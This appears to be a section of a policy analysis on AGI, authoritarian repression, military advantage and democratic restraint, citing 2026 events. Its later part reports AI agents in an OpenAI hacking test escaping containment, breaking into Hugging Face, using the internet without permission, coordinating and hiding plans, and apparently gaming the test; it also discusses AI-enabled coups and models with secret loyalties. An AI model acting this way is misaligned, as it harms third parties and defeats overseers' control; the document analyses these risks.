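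Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. This supports the claim that AI can make regimes harsher, since a government can investigate more people on the same budget. It provides little evidence about whether a regime could do without its police.

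### Suppressing a city-wide protest

Suppose 100,000 people plan to march through a large city and the government wants to stop them. It needs people in many different jobs, and current AI can do some of those jobs much better than others.

| Role | What current systems can do | Whom the government still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts who spot the plan | Read and rank millions of posts | A few people to check the results |
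| Censors | Delete most forbidden posts | Staff to catch new slang and correct errors |
| Clerks who identify protesters | Match faces, phones and records | Officers to check doubtful matches |
| Propagandists | Write and translate endless posts | People who can attract a real audience |
| Commanders | Suggest where to send officers | Someone to give the orders |
| Riot police | Watch the crowd from cameras and drones | Nearly all the officers on the street |
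| Arresting officers and guards | Choose targets and monitor cells | Nearly all of them |
| Prosecutors and judges | Draft charges and verdicts | Officials to approve them |
| Soldiers in reserve | Guide drones and analyse images | Nearly all the troops |

Current AI systems can do most of the desk work of repression but very little of the physical work. Some of the desk work is also unreliable in a crisis. In an experiment with Weibo posts, Eddie Yang found that automated censorship becomes less accurate just when people start to speak out.

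AI can weaken enforcers' power to refuse orders without replacing many of them, because a ruler who needs fewer officers can choose the most loyal ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose the police can spare 3,000 officers to arrest the members of an opposition movement of 100,000 people. In teams of three that each make four arrests a day, the officers can arrest 4,000 people a day, so they would need 25 days to arrest everyone. If AI identifies the 500 main organisers overnight, 375 officers can arrest them all the next day.

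Using surveillance to find and arrest organisers fails to stop a protest if it has no organisers, or if the arrests bring more people onto the streets. China's surveillance did not prevent protests against COVID-19 restrictions in several cities in November 2022. Police traced some participants afterwards through their phones, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

Tracing people after a protest may still discourage the next one. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes a pensioner in the Russian city of Astrakhan who wrote "No to War" on buildings in red marker. The authorities identified him from surveillance footage, and he received three years of restricted freedom. People who expect the same treatment may stay at home, so the government doesn't need riot police.

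### Could such a dictatorship last forever?

The claim of permanent dictatorship assumes much more capable AI, including the robotic police and soldiers that Leopold Aschenbrenner describes. Even if these machines could control crowds, a ruler would still face threats from inside the regime. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that, of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, about two-thirds fell to insiders and only about a tenth fell to popular uprisings.

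Coups need soldiers, so replacing soldiers with obedient machines might deprive plotters of an army. But somebody has to maintain the machines and control their instructions. Plotters might need to win over a dozen engineers instead of several regiments, which could make a coup easier. The ruler could divide control among several officials, but each of them would have some power to refuse orders.

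An AI that obeys one ruler would need instructions for what to do after that ruler dies. The ruler could order it to serve a chosen heir or to enforce the same rules forever. The second option would be new, because no dictator has been able to rely on followers to obey after the dictator's death. This possibility is the best reason to take permanent rule seriously, though it would require an AI that interprets its orders reliably for generations.

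Automated enforcement could also break down. If one model ran the police across a whole country, a single fault or intrusion might disable them everywhere at once. Surveillance companies have already failed to keep their own secrets. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes a series of leaks in 2025, including internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and the military. An AI that could replace nearly all enforcers might also be able to overthrow the ruler, a danger that Victor Shih thinks the Communist Party fears. But the ruler's fall might not free anyone, because whoever seized the system could use it to continue the dictatorship.

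Some sceptics point out that lasting repression doesn't need AGI. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 with informers, prison camps and closed borders. However, the length of their rule makes it more plausible that a tyranny could last even longer.

A dictatorship that used AI to stay in power could do enormous harm even if it weren't permanent, and the evidence doesn't support the claim that it would be. A dictatorship with a 2% chance of falling each year has about a 13% chance of lasting a century. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.5%, that chance would rise to about 61%. Nobody knows how much AGI would change the yearly risk, and it could even raise it by making coups easier.

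### Would stopping AGI abroad reduce repression?

Restricting frontier models would do little about the repression that exists now. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, points out that the AI used for repression goes well beyond language models and frontier models, and that some of it has been in use for years. All the surveillance cases in Anthropic's report involved models less powerful than the company's best. After Anthropic banned the accounts, Mali's government ran its platform on its own computers with other models, according to Axios.

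More ambitious surveillance may depend on better hardware. Business Standard's *China developing AI tool to predict who could pose political risk* describes research by Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells censorship and surveillance software to governments. Geedge was trying to build profiles from phone, social media and location data and use AI to predict who might become a dissident. American officials said Geedge had enough chips for its current products but would probably need better ones than China could obtain for the full version of this tool. The officials have a reason to say that chip restrictions work, because their own government imposes them. But their account is plausible, because continuously analysing a whole population takes far more computing power than investigating a few thousand suspects.

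Preventing domestic repression is therefore a reason to stop AGI abroad mainly if machines will eventually replace police and soldiers. If a democracy reached AGI first, that wouldn't by itself prevent this, since Chinese developers would probably follow within a year. It could also give Chinese security offices better tools sooner, because they have already used American models and can run Chinese models that learned from the American ones. Refusing to sell surveillance equipment would address present abuses more directly, but China makes its own, and other governments could buy it from Chinese companies.

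## Military use and the prospect of decisive superiority

An authoritarian government could also use advanced AI against other countries. For the danger to be as grave as stated in premise 4, the government has to be willing to attack or coerce those countries, and AI has to give it an advantage they can't overcome. China's armed forces have published a good deal about the capabilities they want, but there is much less evidence about when they would use them.

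### "Intelligentized" warfare

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes its modernisation in three overlapping stages. Mechanisation brings modern machinery, "informatization" connects forces through networks and data, and "intelligentization" adds AI and other new technologies. In 2017, Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up the third stage. Bresnick (2024) notes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA has never published official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war.

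Chinese doctrine treats information as the decisive element in modern war. In "system destruction warfare", the PLA would try to paralyse an enemy by hitting the sensors, communications and command posts that coordinate its forces. AI would help find those weak points and strike them before the enemy could react. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general, called the military adoption of AI, or "intelligentization", a rare chance to overtake competitors "on the curve", which explains its appeal to a force that believes it is behind.

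This is weak evidence of aggression, because most large militaries plan for a war with their strongest rival, and the US military is also using AI to speed up its decisions. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to potential suppliers in 2023 and 2024. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to predict political tensions abroad, tools to interfere with satellite signals, or algorithms to track underwater objects by sonar.

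Many of the requests targeted American strengths, especially submarines, which could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan. Much of the undersea work was still groundwork, such as recording normal ocean noise so that software could later detect anything unusual.

Most of the projects were small and had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, though their data exclude classified purchases.

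In 2025, PLA units began asking for DeepSeek's models by name. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes a unit in Anhui that wanted a training range for cyber operations with DeepSeek built in and an "intelligent attack" function. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to translate documents and analyse flight paths. Other requests concerned propaganda and commanding groups of unmanned vehicles. A PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which are subject to US export controls, for research with DeepSeek and Alibaba models.

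Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of notices calling for DeepSeek-based tools, posted over six months on a platform that publishes about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. These findings are consistent with an army that adopts finished models.

A request for a system doesn't prove that anyone built it. According to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and purchasing records but could not establish whether all the products existed.

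The requests allow a rough check on Anthropic's claim that a government can field a new capability within weeks. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the Anhui unit published its request in March. If the supplier then needed the usual three to six months, the unit would have had a working system five to eight months after R1's release. That is very fast by military standards, but slower than Anthropic's estimate. The estimate is more plausible for hackers, who can download a model and start using it the same day.

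### The PLA's own doubts

Chinese military experts worry about AI more than their reputation abroad suggests. Bresnick studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI and found that many of the experts feared untrustworthy systems could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on their own side. More recently, according to Cheung and Lau, defence researchers have complained that one of DeepSeek's models sometimes gives unstable tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. In June 2026 PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, warned that AI sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could distort commanders' assessments (South China Morning Post).

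The newspaper's main reassurance is that a human commander will always have the final say. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched its articles for explicit statements of this and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share containing the reassurance grew from about 4.7% to 6.1%. These keyword counts from an official newspaper show what the PLA is prepared to say in public. Liu Zhen (2026) reported that the newspaper also called for faster adoption of AI in April 2026, after the US-Israeli campaign against Iran.

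*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published in January 2025, is an unusually direct discussion of AGI by two teachers at the PLA's National Defense University. One of them, Hu Xiaofeng, designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargame. Rong and Hu argue that AGI would be far more disruptive than today's military AI because it would speed up science itself. They expect it to reduce some miscalculations but to make leaders overconfident. They warn that if AGI favours the attacker, striking first becomes the best defence. They also doubt that people could control a system more intelligent than themselves, and conclude that AI must remain under human oversight.

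So at least some senior people in the PLA have thought about loss of control. But the article's English translator found no follow-up, and later Chinese military writing turned to practical matters such as how to use DeepSeek.

Xi's purges may weaken whatever restraint these doubts provide. By January 2026, five of the six men he had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone, and the post of chief of the Joint Staff was vacant. Probasco and colleagues say the PLA sees AI advice as a way to compensate for weak officers. Lim points out that such advice would depend partly on reports from those officers, who have reason to exaggerate their units' readiness after watching their superiors disappear. Exaggerated reports would have much less effect on systems that rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines.

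If Lim is right, the PLA's AI may become good at finding targets while remaining bad at predicting whether Xi would win a war. That would make a war begun by mistake more likely, even if Xi is no more aggressive than before.

### Russia

Russia has been much more aggressive than China in recent years, but its AI is much weaker. It invaded Ukraine in 2022 without anything close to AGI. Ukraine's military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could find and select targets on its own using a commercial Nvidia module. Russia has no frontier developer, but its army can download Chinese open-weight models.

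Russia also resists rules on autonomous weapons. At a UN conference in November 2026, around 100 countries supported regulating weapons with little or no human oversight. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and Israel opposed this, and that the conference agreed only to hold more talks. Russia says it values human control but objects to terms such as "meaningful human control" in agreements, because international law doesn't define them. That criticism is fair, but Russia has also resisted negotiating clearer wording.

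### Human control of nuclear weapons

The Soviet Union came close to automating the decision to launch a nuclear attack. Its Perimeter system, often called the "dead hand", entered service in 1985 and was meant to guarantee retaliation if a surprise attack killed the country's leaders. Leaders could activate it in a crisis, and it would then check for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for a loss of contact with the General Staff. If it detected both, a few officers in a deep bunker gained the authority to launch rockets that would send firing orders to the surviving missiles.

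*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls Perimeter a precedent for automating launch decisions. The precedent is only partial, because by most accounts officers still had to decide whether to launch, and the Soviet leadership rejected a fully automatic version. Perimeter could even have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation was certain had less reason to act on an ambiguous warning.

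In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists similar statements by seven nuclear-armed states. Several of them still opposed a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 that called for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*.

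| State | Its own position | Vote on the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases (2026) | Against |
| Russia | Human judgement plays a decisive role (2026) | Against |
| China | Humans take ultimate responsibility and control all relevant weapons (2025) | Abstained |
| Britain and France | Human control of all actions critical to a decision on nuclear use (2022) | Against |
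| India | Nuclear decisions stay under human control (2026) | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Supports human control of nuclear decisions | Abstained |

The United States objected partly to the idea of international rules. When it voted against a related resolution on military AI, its delegation warned of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

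Efforts to turn the pledges into firmer commitments failed again in May 2026, at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), many countries supported a passage on human control, but Russia called it unnecessary and the conference dropped it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired that February.

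Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed a broader commitment in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

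Rulers have a strong selfish reason to keep the nuclear decision for themselves, so the pledges are probably sincere. But a leader could keep the decision and still rely on AI to warn of an attack, estimate its size and list possible responses. With only minutes to decide, the leader might do little more than approve what the system recommends. The nuclear powers have not agreed on what human control means and are not currently discussing how to enforce it.

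*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that automation may appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground. If China or Russia believed that American AI could destroy its nuclear forces in a surprise attack, it would have a reason to build a system like Perimeter with less human involvement.

### The argument for a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's test for a decisive strategic advantage is whether it would allow "complete world domination", so winning a war or having the best army isn't enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out why people expect AGI to provide such an advantage, though they doubt that it would. The argument has four steps:

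1. AGI automates research.
2. Research becomes much faster.
3. The leading country turns the results into superior weapons or cyber tools.
4. Its rivals can't respond in time.

The first step follows almost directly from the definition of AGI, at least for research that people do at a computer. AI already does much of the programming for new AI systems. Physical experiments are harder to automate.

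The size of the speed-up in research is less certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, more than half saw at least an even chance that progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

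If progress ran at ten times its normal pace, a 6-month lead would be worth 5 years of ordinary progress and a 24-month lead 20 years. Leopold Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Although North Korea is decades behind the United States in almost every military technology, its small nuclear arsenal makes invading it extremely dangerous.

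### Can AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a country would have to stop nearly all of the rival's weapons from reaching their targets. Some analysts fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could thwart such efforts with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A state could build decoys, for instance, or move its launchers more often.

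Having many weapons also favours the defender. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker that was 99% effective would still face close to a two-in-three chance that at least one launcher survived, and one missile can carry several warheads, so few leaders would take that risk.

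The calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others. A cyberattack on the command system could disable all the launchers at once, which makes it the most worrying route to a decisive advantage. Militaries can reduce this danger with separate communication systems and older equipment that doesn't depend on networks, but an AI far better than any human hacker might find weaknesses that nobody has thought to protect. Fearon's argument is therefore less convincing for this kind of attack than for better sensors and missiles, where it is strong.

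### Factories and spies

Even brilliant weapon designs have to be tested, bought and produced, and Fearon and others expect the resulting delays to limit the effect of faster research. A new missile defence, for example, needs thousands of interceptors, and soldiers have to learn to use it.

People who expect very fast progress reply that software needs no factory and that AI will also improve manufacturing, including the production of the chips it runs on. The PLA's short deadlines support the point about software. The claim about manufacturing is much harder to judge because nobody has yet seen AGI run a factory. Mines, power stations and safety tests could all slow improvements in manufacturing.

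A spy could also erase a lead by stealing the model's weights or the weapon designs. But how useful a stolen model is depends on how much compute the thief has to run it. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States could have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. China could then steal a model but run far fewer copies of it, so its research would be slower. Stolen weapon designs don't have this drawback, and a country with China's manufacturing capacity might build the weapons first.

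### A 6-month lead and a 24-month lead

The effect of a lead in AGI depends on how quickly each side can turn a model into usable weapons or defences. Suppose the leader needs *T* months after reaching AGI to field a new weapon. Its rival reaches AGI *L* months after the leader does and then needs *R* months to field a defence. The leader has a weapon its rival cannot defend against for *L* + *R* − *T* months, or not at all if the result is zero or less.

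The times in this table are invented for illustration.

| Weapon | *T* | *R* | Unanswered with a 6-month lead | Unanswered with a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tool | 1 | 2 | 7 months | 25 months |
| Factory-made drone swarm | 18 | 9 | Never | 15 months |
| Submarine-tracking network | 60 | 24 | Never | Never |
| The same network, with all work ten times faster | 6 | 2.4 | 2.4 months | 20.4 months |

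With ordinary production times, a 6-month lead helps only in cyber operations. A 24-month lead also provides more than a year of superiority in drones. For the submarine network, the speed of progress matters more than the lead. If all the work becomes ten times faster, the lead stays the same length, but the delays that protected the rival almost disappear. Leads of a few months therefore worry people who expect an explosion in research, but not people who expect normal delays.

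The rival has time to respond to the drones and the submarine network because a defence is assumed to be quicker to field than the weapon. If the rival had to copy the weapon and took as long as the leader, *R* would equal *T*, and the leader's period of superiority would always equal its lead. Slow production would then delay that period without shortening it.

If a rival's spy stole the weights after three months, a 24-month lead would shrink to three months, and the faster submarine network would no longer give the leader any period of superiority. But if the rival was short of compute and took three times as long to build a defence, the leader would still have about four months of superiority (3 + 7.2 − 6).

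These periods give the leader a chance to use a weapon, but none amounts to domination. During the 15 months of drone superiority, the rival's nuclear missiles would still work. The leader would also need to recognise its advantage, which is difficult because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles.

Because American models are ahead, Beijing for now has more reason than Washington to fear such a period. To gain a decisive advantage, China would first have to overtake the United States. It would then need either very fast progress or an unusually long lead, as well as a way to disable American nuclear forces. This is possible, but much less likely than China merely reaching AGI.

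### If the advantage is large but not decisive

China could do serious harm without dominating the world. AI that found American submarines and coordinated thousands of drones might help it win a war over Taiwan while Chinese and American nuclear forces remained intact. For Taiwan's 23 million people, the result could be as hard to reverse as the outcomes of more extreme scenarios. Better cyber tools could also help Beijing threaten power grids or steal secrets without starting a war.

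Fear of a decisive advantage could be dangerous even if the advantage is impossible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that governments worried about a first strike may be quick to attack in a crisis, and some might consider attacking an AGI project before it succeeds. Rong and Hu's article shows that Chinese military thinkers have noticed the same incentive to strike first.

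The claim that the first country to build AGI will rule the world permanently depends on that country gaining a decisive advantage. Without one, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, other countries could catch up, and the first country could not dominate all of them together. Falling behind would still be harmful, as it has been with earlier military technologies, but the second country would have time to recover.

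## Whether democracies would show more restraint

Premise 3 compares democracies with authoritarian governments, so evidence about China alone can't settle it. It also requires evidence about democracies, mainly the United States, whose companies build the strongest models.

### Restraints that worked in 2026

Democracies may show more restraint because many people outside the government can object to a dangerous or abusive deployment, and the government can't easily silence them. Each of the usual checks on democratic governments had some effect in 2026, though the effect of elections is the hardest to show.

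Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The government retaliated, and Anthropic sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that officials had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process.

Outside evaluators have found failures that companies might have preferred to keep private. In May, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models.

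Journalists have in turn exposed the limits of the evaluators' work. When METR later investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI set the terms, restricted the inquiry to one week of events and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

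ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats also responded to the attack, with separate demands for information. It is hard to know how much fear of voters motivated them, but politicians who face elections have a reason to be seen responding.

A Chinese company in a similar dispute with the army would have no independent court to turn to. But most of these restraints took effect only after something had gone wrong, which is a serious weakness if a single deployment of AGI could do irreversible harm.

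### The defence department and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

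On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. He threatened otherwise to exclude the company as a "supply chain risk" or to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies. Anthropic still refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

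The California judge found the official justification weak. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model. The day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, one of his senior officials was still negotiating with it and wrote that the two sides were "very close". The judge concluded on 27 August that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic, but added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

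Anthropic lost a parallel case in Washington, over a designation under a different law, when an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the department on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised, and that the company's motives, however noble, did not matter. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree. For now the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work.

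The dispute was about who should set the limits, and it doesn't show that the department planned to use Claude to spy on Americans or build autonomous weapons. The department had a democratic argument, since voters choose the commander-in-chief but not the executives of AI companies. Anthropic accepts that the government makes military decisions. On this view Congress should write the limits, but it had not written the two in dispute.

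A supplier's refusal does little to restrain a customer that can go elsewhere. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Department of Defense was about to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers. Anthropic could not have enforced its limits even if it had kept the contract, because they were only written terms and the company can't see how the department uses Claude. Its refusal made the issue public but did not stop the military from seeking the same uses from other suppliers.

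The surveillance limit also protected only Americans. Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects mass surveillance and propaganda against a democracy's own population, but thinks democracies may use such tools against autocratic adversaries. The Decoder points out that US immigration officers use software from Palantir, one of Anthropic's partners, to track down migrants. Courts and elections protect citizens much better than they protect migrants or foreigners, so they do more to restrain a government from repressing its own citizens than from aggression abroad.

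### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, the company had switched off the usual safeguards because it expected the test environment to contain the models. The models got out, broke into Hugging Face and copied private code, apparently while looking for answers to the test. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems.

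OpenAI published its findings in August. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an internal team had noticed agents using the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised the alarm on 27 June. Staff on duty then decided the test could continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for succeeding by unintended methods, which may have encouraged the behaviour. METR's investigation found that the agents had coordinated their plans and tried to keep them secret.

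This was recklessness by a company in a democracy, and neither censorship nor secret police caused it. The warnings reached people who could have stopped the test but saw no need to. A free society makes it easier to report bad news, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

The response was much better. OpenAI disclosed the attack the same month, paused some of its work and delayed its next model. By early October, California's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, 15 other states were seeking information, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the whole industry, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. By contrast, Moscow hid the truth about the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax leak for 13 years.

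American openness still depends partly on companies' goodwill. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman who wants mandatory reporting, complained to The Indian Express that reporting such incidents was still voluntary. OpenAI would have struggled to hide an attack on another company, which could investigate for itself, but it could more easily have kept quiet about an escape that harmed only its own systems.

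### Who is in office, and what binds them

Trump rejected calls to slow AI development in September 2026. He said the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). On 29 September he and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed safety standards, but these are voluntary. In 2025 he had signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety.

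Trump leads the current administration, which runs the executive branch until voters replace it. The American state outlasts any administration and also includes Congress, the courts and the 50 state governments, which often disagree with the president. California's attorney general has opposed three federal attempts to block state AI rules, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that California's governor has also signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards.

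The people in office would decide whether a democracy deploys an AGI, perhaps in secret. People who expect democracies to be careful are usually thinking of the whole state, but the rest of it might be too slow to stop those officials. Anthropic waited more than five months for its judgment in California, almost as long as the American lead over China in AI. Courts can act faster in an emergency, but they may not want to. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during a war.

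It also matters whether law or custom restrains the people in office. A law binds them until someone changes it, and courts can enforce it. Custom, which includes promises, habits and concern for reputation, can adapt faster than law, but the people it restrains can usually abandon it. The defence department had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for more than a year when Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that every AI contract permit "any lawful use". That left the law as the only limit, and Anthropic complained that the law has gaps.

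Much of America's restraint on frontier AI rests on custom rather than law, including the September standards and the access that companies give METR. China's guidance on loss of control is also advisory, so in this respect the two countries are closer than their political systems suggest. The European Union relies more on law. It can fine companies up to 3% of their annual sales, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the EU planned formal investigations of both companies. But its AI Act exempts some research, and that exemption may cover the escapes because they happened during tests.

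### How fear of a rival weakens rules at home

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments have made a bad trade by dropping safety rules in the hope that faster development will make them more secure. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Each government cites its rival as the reason, and the rival can then cite that deregulation to justify its own. Both end up with fewer safeguards and little or no lasting advantage. In 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China, but the ban did not become law.

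Abiri argues that deregulating AI harms even the country that does it, because leads disappear quickly, good rules don't slow companies much, and unsafe AI makes everyone less secure. This is a stronger claim than saying that countries face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by deregulating whatever the other does. If Abiri is right, a country should keep its rules even when its rival has none.

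His evidence is uneven. He argues that leads don't last because the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But even a small gap in scores can mean a lag long enough to matter if AI greatly speeds up research. His claim that rules are cheap relies heavily on studies of environmental regulation, which are weak evidence of what it would cost to delay a frontier model for safety tests. His argument is most convincing for inexpensive rules, such as mandatory incident reporting.

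The evidence of this behaviour is also stronger for Washington than for Beijing. American officials often cite China when they oppose regulation, whereas China added rules on AI companions and agents in 2026, even as it pushed companies to catch up. Still, Abiri identifies a problem for people who accept premise 3. If a democracy abandons its safeguards because it expects a dictatorship to be reckless, it reduces the difference in restraint that was supposed to make its victory safer.

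### A seizure of power inside a democracy

A democracy that built AGI first might not remain a democracy. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to do this.

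AI that surpassed the best human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design could replace the supporters a coup normally needs, much as it could replace a dictator's enforcers. A few people might have exclusive access to it. Only a handful of organisations can afford to build frontier models, and their number could fall as costs rise or if the government merges them. Once AI automates AI research, the leading project could pull far ahead of the others. Its chief executive, or an official who oversees it, could then cite security to restrict the best system to a small circle.

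That circle could have the AI develop autonomous weapons without any human staff who might alert the public, or have it take control of robots the army already uses. It wouldn't need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A less violent group could use the AI to plan propaganda and find weaknesses in the constitution.

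Exclusive access would also make two other dangers worse, and Davidson and his colleagues propose safeguards against all three.

| Danger | Example | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A few people have exclusive access | A company keeps its best model for its executives | Share abilities with several independent groups; apply security rules to executives; avoid a single national project |
| AI workers obey one leader | Military robots follow the president even when an order is illegal | Make government AI follow the law; let nobody command enough military AI for a coup |
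| AI has secret loyalties | A chief executive has one model train its successors to serve him | Audit models, training data and code; buy military AI from several suppliers |

All of this requires AI far more capable than today's, and the first deployments might be too limited or too unreliable for a coup. Davidson and his colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. They put more trust in measures that no one person can remove, such as oversight by several institutions and terms of service that the technology enforces.

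The Anthropic dispute suggests that some of these measures could be harder to keep than their proponents hope. The Washington court treated restrictions built into Claude as a reason the department could fear the company, so a supplier might lose its military contracts for making its terms technically binding. Using several suppliers makes it harder for one company to plant a secret loyalty throughout the army, but it also lets the government replace any company that refuses an order.

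The proposal to avoid a single national project conflicts with the USCC's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program". Such a programme might increase the American lead over China, but it would also put the most powerful AI in fewer hands. If the reason for wanting democracies to win is that dictators can't be trusted with AGI, it also matters who would control AGI after a democracy wins.

### What a fair comparison needs

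A test of premise 3 has to compare deployments of the same kind. Comparing China's surveillance of Uyghurs with Anthropic's refusal to help with surveillance would be misleading, because the first is a state policy and the second is a company's decision. A fairer comparison is between what the two governments' security agencies do with similar tools. China's treatment of Uyghurs is far more repressive than anything in the American examples above. Similarly, the Hugging Face attack is better compared with escapes from Chinese developers' own tests than with Chinese companies' release of model weights, because the attack began with a test that went wrong, whereas the companies publish weights on purpose.

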